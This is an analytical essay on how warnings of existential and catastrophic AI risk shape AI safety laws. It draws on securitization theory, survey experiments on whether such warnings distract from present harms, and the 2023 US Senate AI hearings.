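# How existential and catastrophic risk language affects the AI safety laws that legislatures adopt

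## Securitization theory and the two claims about AI risk language

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws require companies that build or use AI systems to prevent harm. Frontier-risk measures target severe harm from the most capable general models. They may require a developer to publish a safety framework, report incidents, submit to audits or hold a licence. Present-harm measures deal with what AI already does to people, such as discrimination, deepfakes, loss of privacy and harm to children.

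Since 2023, scientists, company executives and campaigners have told legislators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Observers disagree about how this language has affected the law. According to the crowding-out hypothesis, it takes attention, time or political support away from other safety measures. According to the legitimation hypothesis, it makes legislators willing to accept safety measures they would otherwise have rejected.

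Both hypotheses concern the political effect of claims about survival, which international relations scholars study through securitization theory. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Ole Wæver sketched the idea in 1989, and Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Other scholars call them the Copenhagen School. Earlier security scholars tried to establish which dangers were real and how large they were. The Copenhagen School studies how people come to treat something as a threat to survival, and what a government may then do that it could not do before. A scholar can therefore apply the theory to AI without deciding whether AI threatens humanity, since a warning can succeed or fail politically whether or not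 it is true.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

A securitization begins when an actor, usually someone with enough standing to be heard, such as a minister, a general or a well-known scientist, says that a threat will destroy something unless it is stopped. The thing said to be in danger is called the referent object. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde kept the traditional link between security and survival, but they looked for claims about survival in five sectors, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists as the military, environmental, economic, societal and political. A referent object can therefore be a state, an economy or a culture.

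The actor asks an audience, the people whose agreement the plan needs, for an extraordinary measure that the normal rules would forbid or allow only after long argument. In Buzan and Wæver's 2003 definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), a shared belief in the threat makes possible "a call for urgent and exceptional measures to deal with the threat". Until the audience agrees, the actor has made only a securitizing move.

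The best-known securitizing move about AI is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published in 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues from the securitizing actor's standing, saying that the sentence should be taken seriously because many of the people who signed it are leaders in the field and independent of industry. The threat is AI, the referent object is humanity, and the audience is anyone who sets priorities. The sentence proposes no specific measure, so a legislator who agreed with every word would still not know which bill to vote for.

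Humanity is also an unusual referent object. Securitization on a scale larger than the state is called macrosecuritization, and the Cold War is the model case. Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, names the Global War on Terror as the only possible successor to the Cold War in this respect. Scholars of existential risk have since tried to define a security policy for the whole species. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, discuss a 2020 essay by Sears that compares existential security with national and human security by scale, referent object, order of threats and means. The means are the difficult part because no legislature represents humanity as a whole. Anyone who speaks for humanity has to ask a national or European legislature to act, and its members answer to a small fraction of the people said to be in danger. Speakers therefore have a standing reason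 to describe the threat as one to the nation instead, as many in Washington did in 2025.

Scholars disagree about when a securitization has succeeded. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, found two answers in the 1998 book. In one passage, success requires an existential threat, emergency action and a break with the rules that normally bind the parties. In another, it requires only that someone argue that there is an existential threat, and nobody needs to adopt an emergency measure. Floyd also suggests a test of what counts as exceptional in liberal democracies, where governments rarely suspend the law. A measure passes if it is a new law or power that people consider permissible only because of the threat, or if it turns an existing security apparatus on a new kind of problem. A ban on training the most powerful AI models would pass this test, but a duty to publish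 a safety policy probably would not, since legislators impose disclosure duties on banks and food companies without arguing that survival is at stake.

### The legislature as audience

Securitization researchers long paid little attention to who the audience is. In 2005, Thierry Balzacq distinguished moral support from formal support. Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, applied this distinction to the British government's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The public could give moral support by agreeing that Iraq was a security matter, while Parliament gave formal support by agreeing that the extraordinary means were justified. Roe judged formal support more crucial. He therefore divided securitization into two stages: identification, when an audience accepts the danger, and mobilization, when it accepts the means.

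A legislature can stop between identification and mobilization. Its members may say on the record that AI could cause human extinction and then vote against every bill that responds to that risk. Opinion polls on extinction, and for the most part hearings, are evidence of identification, while votes are evidence of mobilization. A single vote is not always enough, because a bill may need approval from a committee, two chambers and an executive, and each can refuse. The audience is even harder to determine in the EU. Floyd (2018), in *Collective securitisation in the EU*, reports Sperling and Webber's view that in a formal collective such as the EU or NATO, the member states are the audience and the organisation is the actor. For AI legislation, the member states are only part of the audience, because the European Parliament must also approve it.

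An audience may also have interests that make it hard to frighten. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, cites American attempts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Whether these attempts succeed depends on European firms, publics and policymakers, some of whom have had good commercial experience with the hardware.

Legislators are often actors too. A senator who opens a hearing with a warning about extinction is addressing colleagues, witnesses and voters at once. Floyd would drop the audience from the theory, partly because the Copenhagen School fixed its role in advance. In her version, a securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, a relevant agent changes its behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by citing that threat. This goes too far for legislation, because a bill needs a majority to become law. Her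 third condition is still useful because it directs attention to the findings, recitals and sponsors' speeches that give the reasons for a law. If a legislature regulates frontier models for the sake of consumers or national industry, the warning about extinction did not justify the law, even if it came first.

How a legislature passes a bill is also evidence of securitization. Roe argued in a later article, which Floyd discusses, that a parliament can take part in extraordinary politics by fast-tracking a bill. A safety bill passed in a week because members believed there was no time would be closer to securitization than the same text passed after two years of amendment.

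### Speech and routine

The most common objection to the Copenhagen School is that it overrates speech. Wæver took the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language. A speech act is an utterance that does something by being spoken, as a promise does. In his early version, saying "security" is enough to create the emergency. The 1998 book also describes a process in which an actor proposes and an audience decides, which is hard to reconcile with the early version. Oren and Solomon discuss this tension in *WMD, WMD, WMD* and propose instead that speakers securitize by ritually repeating an ambiguous phrase, like the one in their title. Their account doesn't require anyone to be persuaded by an argument. "Existential risk" could work the same way, in which case counting how often legislators say it would show how far the phrase had spread but little about what they believed.

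Critics known as the Paris School, among them Didier Bigo, go further and hold that security is also the product of routine, including border checks, databases, surveillance tools and the daily habits of officials. In their usual case, migration, a police force that builds a system to screen travellers treats them as dangerous whether or not a minister ever describes them as a threat. Hansen notes that the Copenhagen School partly concedes the point. Its members accept that a securitization may become so established in institutions that nobody needs to speak of it, but they supply no method for identifying such cases.

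For AI, the equivalent routines are model evaluations, technical standards, export licences and government purchasing rules. A legislature may never mention survival and still give an agency powers that its staff use on the assumption that a model is dangerous. The evidence therefore has to include the duties and powers in the statute as well as the debates.

### Threats and risks

Some writers on security went on to claim that risk had become the new security, with emergency measures made permanent and aimed at merely possible dangers. Corry (2012) replied in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* that risk politics has its own logic. Under the threat logic, an actor points to a direct cause of harm, such as an enemy, and asks for the means to stop it. Under the risk logic, an actor points to the conditions that make harm possible and asks for long-term precaution. Corry calls this riskification.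 Its results, in a passage that Floyd quotes, are "programmes for permanent changes aimed at reducing vulnerability and boosting governance-capacity".

Two campaigners may believe equally firmly that AI threatens human extinction and still want different laws. One, who thinks of a superintelligent system as something like a hostile power, will want a ban on building it. The other, who thinks of the risk in terms of lax testing, poor security around model files and unreported accidents, will want safety frameworks, audits and incident reports for as long as the technology exists.

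Floyd objects that Corry lets the scholar decide whether officials are following a logic of security or a logic of risk, whatever the officials think they are doing. There is also evidence that the two logics mix. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, Methmann and Rothe found that speakers in global climate politics often used the language of crisis and even apocalypse, but rarely obtained exceptional measures. The result was piecemeal, technocratic risk management, which they attribute to the way a politics of apocalypse combines the two logics. If AI policy follows the same path, we should expect apocalyptic speeches to be followed by laws that mostly require paperwork. That outcome would not show whether the speeches failed or were the reason the laws passed.

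### The way back to ordinary politics

Desecuritization is the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics, or its removal from the security agenda. The Copenhagen School generally prefers it in the long run. It is difficult to observe because, as Hansen points out, nobody can achieve it by announcement. Declaring that something is no longer a threat still involves talking about threats. She sorted the published case studies into four forms of desecuritization.

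In stabilisation, people begin to discuss an issue in terms other than security while the larger conflict stays in the background. Her example is détente, the easing of Cold War tensions, when each side accepted the other as legitimate and both remained. The objection is that stabilisation is conservative because it can prop up a bad state of affairs. In an AI version, a legislature would stop talking about extinction and settle into regular reports on "systemic risk" without resolving the original fear.

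Replacement occurs when one issue leaves the security agenda as another enters. For example, Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran became less of a security matter while northern Iraq became more of one. Some scholars think replacement is inevitable because a political community always needs an enemy. Hansen treats this as one of several positions. If legislators stopped describing AI as a danger to humanity and began describing a rival country's AI as a danger to the nation, they would be replacing one securitization with another.

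Rearticulation removes an issue from the security agenda by offering a political solution to the underlying grievance. Hansen cites the Danish-German border, which the two sides fought over in the nineteenth century. A referendum in 1920 and later policies for the minorities on each side made it an ordinary political issue, and eventually it was hardly an issue at all. However, no settlement is final, and people may call a matter resolved when nobody has dealt with the grievance. An AI law could serve as a rearticulation only if those who raised the alarm accepted it as a solution.

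Silencing occurs when an issue or a group disappears from security discussion without any solution. Megan MacKenzie's research shows that in Sierra Leone after the civil war, officials and aid organisations treated male ex-fighters as a danger to the peace and paid for programmes to resettle them. They described the women who had fought as victims and camp followers, and the women lost out on the money. Hansen thinks this form strains the theory, because most issues have never been security issues and their absence proves nothing. It is also the form closest to the complaint that AI harms go without funds and attention when nobody presents them as a threat to survival.

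Her four forms are ideal types, and a single case may combine several.

### What counts as existential

All this depends on words keeping their meaning, and in politics they often do not. *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (Sartori, 1970) describes this problem in political science. Political scientists had taken a vocabulary made for Western states and applied it to the whole world, as the number of states rose from about 80 in 1946 towards 150. A term's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of properties a thing must have for the term to apply. Sartori saw one legitimate way to widen a term, which was to remove some of the required properties and keep the rest exact. He pictured this as climbing a ladder of abstraction. "Civil service" presupposes a modern state, "administration" presupposes less and so applies more widely, and "staff" applies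 almost anywhere. In concept stretching, by contrast, the user applies the term to more cases and lets its required properties go vague. To check for this, Sartori would ask what the term excludes. Theorists who saw politics as a contest of "groups" had never said what a group was not, so they found groups everywhere.

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes this definition but prefers a version, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's, that refers to humanity's extinction or an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive. Ord adds that a true existential catastrophe is a single decisive event.

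Kasirzadeh calls this picture the decisive hypothesis. The usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys humanity to get the materials. She contrasts this hypothesis with an accumulative one, in which smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irrecoverable collapse. In her scenario, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and rights violations build up over years, and then a cyberattack on power grids across three continents causes the collapse. She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that none was as interconnected as ours, citing how fast Covid-19 spread disruption across the world.

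Kasirzadeh's broader use of "existential risk" is legitimate by Sartori's rule because she drops one property, suddenness, and keeps irreversibility. But almost any harm from AI might contribute to a slow collapse, so a legislator could describe a bill on deepfakes or hiring software as a measure against existential risk. Kasirzadeh says the critical thresholds need careful work and leaves their values to other research. Until someone sets them, it is hard to name an AI harm that the accumulative hypothesis excludes.

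Lawmakers have mostly written laws about catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large harm short of extinction, rather than existential risk. Several laws define it by numbers. California's 2025 statute, for instance, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Such a definition is exact, but it drops two properties of existential risk, permanence and harm to all of humanity. Because the word changes along with the properties, the concept of existential risk is not stretched unless a sponsor or an opponent calls the resulting law a law against extinction.

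Numerical thresholds still depend on clear concepts. Sartori insisted that one must form a concept before measuring it, because one has to know what is being measured. A threshold of fifty casualties, for example, does not specify how directly the model must have caused them. A threshold that counts a single incident fits Kasirzadeh's decisive picture of disaster but leaves out the accumulative one. She worries that if separate rules cover social, catastrophic and existential risks, dangers will build up in the gaps between those rules, which she calls the risk fragmentation problem.

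### Crowding out and legitimation as testable claims

People who make the crowding-out claim usually assume that some resource, such as attention, is scarce. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes one speaker who argues that speculative talk obscures the harms AI does now and distracts people from analysing them. Securitization theorists have long made a similar comparison between terrorism and road traffic, which kills far more people and gets far less emergency attention.

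Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a different mechanism. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have invoked an arms race and speculative existential risks to replace established safety methods and terms with ill-defined ones, which has lowered the standard that military AI must meet. This mechanism weakens the content of safety rules, and could do so without changing the number of hearings. Because the paper covers national security and military use, it suggests what to look for in civilian statutes but is not evidence that the same weakening has happened there.

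Survey experiments can test whether warnings of extinction make individuals care less about present harms. Their results may not apply to legislatures, because a person can worry about two dangers at once more easily than a committee can hear two bills in the same hour. If either hypothesis is true of legislatures, the official record should contain signs of it.

| Part of the record | If crowding out is true | If legitimation is true |
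|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Time on present harms falls as existential language rises | Time on AI safety of every kind grows |
| Fate of bills | Present-harm bills stall while frontier-risk bills advance | Frontier-risk bills pass that earlier failed or found no sponsor |
| Votes | Former supporters abandon present-harm bills and cite the larger danger | Members who usually oppose regulation vote for a frontier-risk measure and cite severe harm |
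| Text | Present-harm duties drop out as severe-harm duties come in | Findings, recitals or sponsors tie the duties to severe harm |
| Comparison | Similar legislatures that heard less of the language pass more present-harm measures | Similar legislatures that heard less of it pass fewer frontier-risk measures |

The comparison in the last row is the strongest evidence but the hardest to get, because no two legislatures differ only in what witnesses told them. The other signs are easier to find but also easier to misread. Present-harm bills fail for many reasons, including industry lobbying, so a stalled bill supports crowding out only with evidence that existential language helped to stall it. A session that passes many present-harm laws refutes the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a legislature has room for only one kind of AI safety. It does not refute the hypothesis as a whole,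 since more might have passed without the distraction.

The passage of a frontier-risk measure after extinction warnings is not enough to confirm the legitimation claim, because legislators may have passed it for other reasons. If they passed it only once its sponsors had stopped mentioning extinction, that would count against the claim. The two claims could both be true, if warnings helped one kind of law and hurt another, or both be false, if warnings changed nothing or provoked a backlash. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* compares AI doom to a new religion that does harm once it controls regulation, and hearing about extinction would make a legislator who shared that view less willing to pass a frontier-risk measure.

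Four questions draw out the evidence in any legislative episode:

1. Who claimed what? The speaker matters, and so do the threat, the referent object and the exact word, because "existential", "catastrophic" and "national security" make different claims.
2. What did they ask for? It may have been a ban, a licence, an audit, a disclosure duty or, as with the sentence of 2023, no particular measure.
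3. What passed? The answer includes the thresholds, the penalties and the reasons legislators gave, and sometimes it is a veto or a bill that never left committee.
4. What became of present-harm measures in the same session, and did anyone who helped or blocked them mention the larger danger?

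## Survey experiments on extinction warnings and concern about present harms

Critics of extinction warnings usually state the crowding-out hypothesis as a complaint that the warnings distract from present harms. Most of them made this complaint in interviews and opinion pieces in 2023, and a few have since developed it at length. Survey researchers have tested one part of it, whether reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination, misinformation or lost jobs, and found that on the whole it does not. The experiments offer much less evidence about whether legislatures respond the same way.

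### The distraction argument

The most developed version of this objection comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI carries long-term risks but object to ranking those risks by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. They trace this ranking to longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by calculation. If a trillion people might one day live, a one per cent chance of losing them all counts as much as ten billion deaths, more than the present population of the world. A legislator who reasoned this way would never have cause to put biased hiring software ahead of extinction, however good the evidence of bias. Müller and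 Spielkamp conclude that the two concerns cannot simply share the agenda, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

Müller and Spielkamp also doubt the numbers in the calculation. The probability of extinction comes from polling experts about something that has never happened, so it reflects personal judgement rather than repeated trials like those behind the probability of a coin landing heads. They also suspect that forecasters favour dangers with short causal chains because these are easier to model. In a longer chain, human rights violations wear down democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and that failure leaves them unable to deal with any existential threat. Müller and Spielkamp think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as a misaligned AI, though they admit that the suspected bias needs empirical research.

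Müller and Spielkamp point to money and staff as evidence of influence on lawmakers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had put $336 million into AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show that Heinrich neglected present harms, and Müller and Spielkamp don't name any bill that was made worse.

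Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, blames AI companies for the focus on existential risk. When science turned against cigarettes in the 1950s, tobacco executives asked for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead announce that their own products might one day end civilisation, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and makes the companies look like the only people able to control the danger. Part of the evidence is timing. Neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 European Commission document listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. This sequence is consistent with a corporate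 strategy, but von der Leyen may also have been reacting to a year in which chatbots had suddenly improved. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have proof that anyone planned the strategy, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

Other critics object to the concepts themselves. Milton Mueller, of Georgia Tech's school of public policy, criticizes the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities like a human's. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is subtitled "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Distortion is a separate complaint from distraction, since a legislature could spend plenty of time on AI and still write rules for the wrong kind of system.

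Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention to one imagined future takes it away from other futures or from present problems. They also say that the catastrophic narrative creates "political lock-in effects". Their examples are von der Leyen's speech, the appointment of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a Californian bill on catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed that bill, which makes it a poor example of lock-in. Their systematic evidence is about the academic literature. In September 2024 they searched two databases, found 233 records and kept 81 papers on AI and existential risk, almost none of which discussed the chips, money, ownership or politics on which AI development depends. If correct, this finding is a reason to trust the literature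 less, but it doesn't show how legislators spent their time.

### Replies to the argument before the experiments

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) used press coverage to reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harm. In their version, such talk distracts through four effects: it raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write proposals about AI that does not yet exist. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract from real harm if it did happen.

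Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Executives are prominent in the debate, as they are in most industries, and tobacco and energy executives used their prominence to play down risks. Kayser-Bril also sees this contrast with tobacco, but takes it as a sign of a cleverer strategy. Swoboda and colleagues think that strategy would be risky, because a company that frightens legislators is likely to get more regulation. They also note that California's governor signed several deepfake bills in the same season as the veto. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do a lot to reduce present harms but little to prevent extinction. One of the co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised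 the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so both this reply and AlgorithmWatch's attack come from interested parties.

Their "suggestive" evidence that attention is not zero-sum came from Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the existential-risk camp. In 2023 he compared Google searches before and after that spring's warnings and found that interest in algorithmic bias and AI ethics had risen. In a simple statistical model, more searches for existential risk were associated with slightly fewer for copyright and slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, but for most topics the effect could have been zero. Funding also continued, and in August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than it had ever given the group before. Grunewald did count the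 UK's AI Safety Summit as some evidence of distraction, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction.

He called each strand of evidence weak. Grants take months to arrange, so a foundation that lost interest in the summer of 2023 might not have shown it by November, and search volume changes for many reasons. The check is now useful mainly as a record of the first half-year. It did not find the collapse of interest in present harms that the most extreme version of the distraction argument implies.

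### Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments

Experiments separate the effect of a warning from other causes by choosing at random who hears it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 included 3,000 Americans, Study 2 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

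Participants were divided into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening text: one group read about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its immediate dangers, and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in tone.

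Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. To rate capability, they said how likely it was that AI would cause or be capable of causing a given harm. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that this question mixes two things, and added separate ratings of how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the change in average rating among those who read the extinction headlines. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

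| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
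| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading the extinction headlines made participants think AI was somewhat more capable of existential harm. In Study 1 it also made them think AI was more capable of immediate harm, which is the opposite of a distraction effect. Across all the groups in Study 3, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and more within AI's power, and they rated the impact of the two about the same.

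The change of −0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that favours the critics. It was clearly significant before the correction for multiple tests, but afterwards missed the 0.05 threshold by 0.001. Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to check their earlier findings, and this one did not replicate. Study 3 found a change of +0.11 (uncorrected p = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. Among Americans, this rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not a small one. Study 3 cannot rule out a fall among Britons, who made up half of Study 2's sample, because it did not include them.

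The article's title is a little bolder than its results, which the researchers summarise as no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that people who discuss distant dangers do not necessarily become less alert to current ones.

### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners want people to sign petitions and call their representatives, not just to be alert, and some who fear extinction themselves have concluded that talking about it does not persuade people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* as members of the AI safety community, want stronger rules against catastrophic risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality,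 mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Respondents saw each message three or four times on average, alongside different messages, and could not rate them all as important. Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second, and the children messages did well regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, with most of their support coming from Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

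Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI. The test is also limited because respondents give up nothing by calling a message compelling, and three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, so a better or worse message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too. Even a theme that people find compelling may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but tended to think that retraining was their own responsibility.

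These results are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's because the respondents had different tasks. Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate every harm as serious, and extinction warnings added to their worries without displacing any. Trippenbach's respondents had to leave something out, and they left out extinction. Respondents in both studies remained concerned about present harms. If extinction warnings do crowd out present harms in law, it is probably not because voters have stopped caring about those harms.

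The message test also casts some doubt on the legitimation hypothesis. Legislators who hear from constituents about AI will mostly hear about jobs and children, which gives them little political cover for a vote on extinction risk. Polls that measure only agreement can hide this, because respondents can agree that something should be a global priority without saying what it should come before. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an account of a survey at a Harvard event, cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed.

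### From public concern to committee time

A legislature's agenda is more like a forced-choice question than a rating scale, but survey respondents do not set that agenda, and the people who do may have no particular reason to follow them. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Drawing on earlier political research, they argue that elites and institutions largely decide the outcome when the public ranks an issue low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero for years, through every open letter and summit, and rose only in late August 2025, after press reports of suicides linked to chatbots.

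The survey experiments leave the strongest form of the distraction argument mostly untested. Müller and Spielkamp worry about grants, fellowships and advisers, and Kayser-Bril about executives with access to heads of government. These influences could work without changing what newspaper readers think. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against the idea that the warnings simply distract individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

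Reading five headlines once also tells us little about the effects of years of campaigning. Repeated warnings might wear people out, or might teach them to associate "AI safety" only with extinction. By 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of warnings, so the experiment compared people who had heard a good deal with people who had heard a little more. The control group also read no news in the experiment, so it tested the effect of adding extinction headlines. Critics of the press complain that extinction stories replace stories about bias. Testing that would require comparing readers of extinction headlines with readers of headlines about immediate harms.

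Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a route into law that neither hypothesis describes. Public anger about a present harm, such as suicides linked to chatbots, could lead legislators to require testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, and these requirements could later help address catastrophic risks. They compare this with the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came to be grouped together as "the environment". If they are right, warnings about present harms would help legitimize frontier-risk measures. They acknowledge that legislators might instead stop at age limits for chatbots.

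### Experiments with legislators

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system with which participants co-write a story about their own life under a possible policy future. The technique addresses the lack of personal connection that Trippenbach's team thinks makes extinction messages weak. Compared with reading a standard description of the scenario, co-writing made a risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in one policy area and 0.38 in the other. The gain in policy attitudes over the standard description was 0.54 standard deviations for satellite cybersecurity but only 0.16 for science funding, where co-writing did not do statistically significantly better than unrelated writing. The experiment therefore shows that making people feel closer to a risk need not change their policy views by much. It did not test extinction warnings, though campaigners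 could try the technique on them.

A few studies of AI policy have examined legislators. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment in which the researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information and some only described the think tank. The emails presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers counted clicks on links and sign-ups for a webinar, and found that stories engaged offices as well as expert information did. This gives some support to Kayser-Bril's guess that politicians found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. But the experiment did not test an extinction frame, and it measured engagement rather than votes.

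Other researchers have measured legislators' and officials' opinions without trying to change them. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff (2025) surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and followed debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to study how an issue that had seemed bipartisan might become partisan. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports on surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023. Studies like these can show what officeholders think, but not whether warnings influenced their views.

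A direct test would look more like the field experiments in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018), which measured how staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion change legislators' positions on bills. A researcher could randomly assign legislators to briefings on extinction risk, present harms or both, then record which AI bills each legislator sponsored and supported. Legislators in different groups sit on the same committees and talk to each other, so a warning given to one may reach the others and weaken the comparison. The experiment also wouldn't cover enactment, because each state has only one governor and researchers can't randomly assign vetoes. Evidence on that step has to come from the histories of particular bills.

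## The US Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk on 30 May. Between those dates, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law began a series of hearings on AI. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, led them with its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri. The public record of the hearings shows how senators responded to the extinction claim when people who had made it testified.

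### The first hearing, May 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified on 16 May 2023 with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticizes the industry. According to the official transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested a milder reading: "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." He added that job losses were his own biggest nightmare.

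Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear, and said he doubted that it was unemployment. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He did not repeat the word "humanity", or object that the chair had recast his warning about a threat to humanity as one about a threat to the American worker.

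Other senators described different large dangers and proposed different measures to address them. The table includes what Blumenthal and Hawley said at the second hearing, in July.

| Senator | The danger | The measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey Graham (Republican) | A technology that could "disrupt life as we know it", for good or ill | An agency that grants licences and can take them away |
| John Kennedy (Republican) | A "berserk wing" of the AI community that could "kill all of us" | None; he asked each witness for two or three reforms |
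| Mazie Hirono (Democrat) | "Major harms" once AI matches human abilities | Possibly licensing, after much more thought |
| Cory Booker (Democrat) | "Terrifying" concentration of corporate power | A specialised agency |
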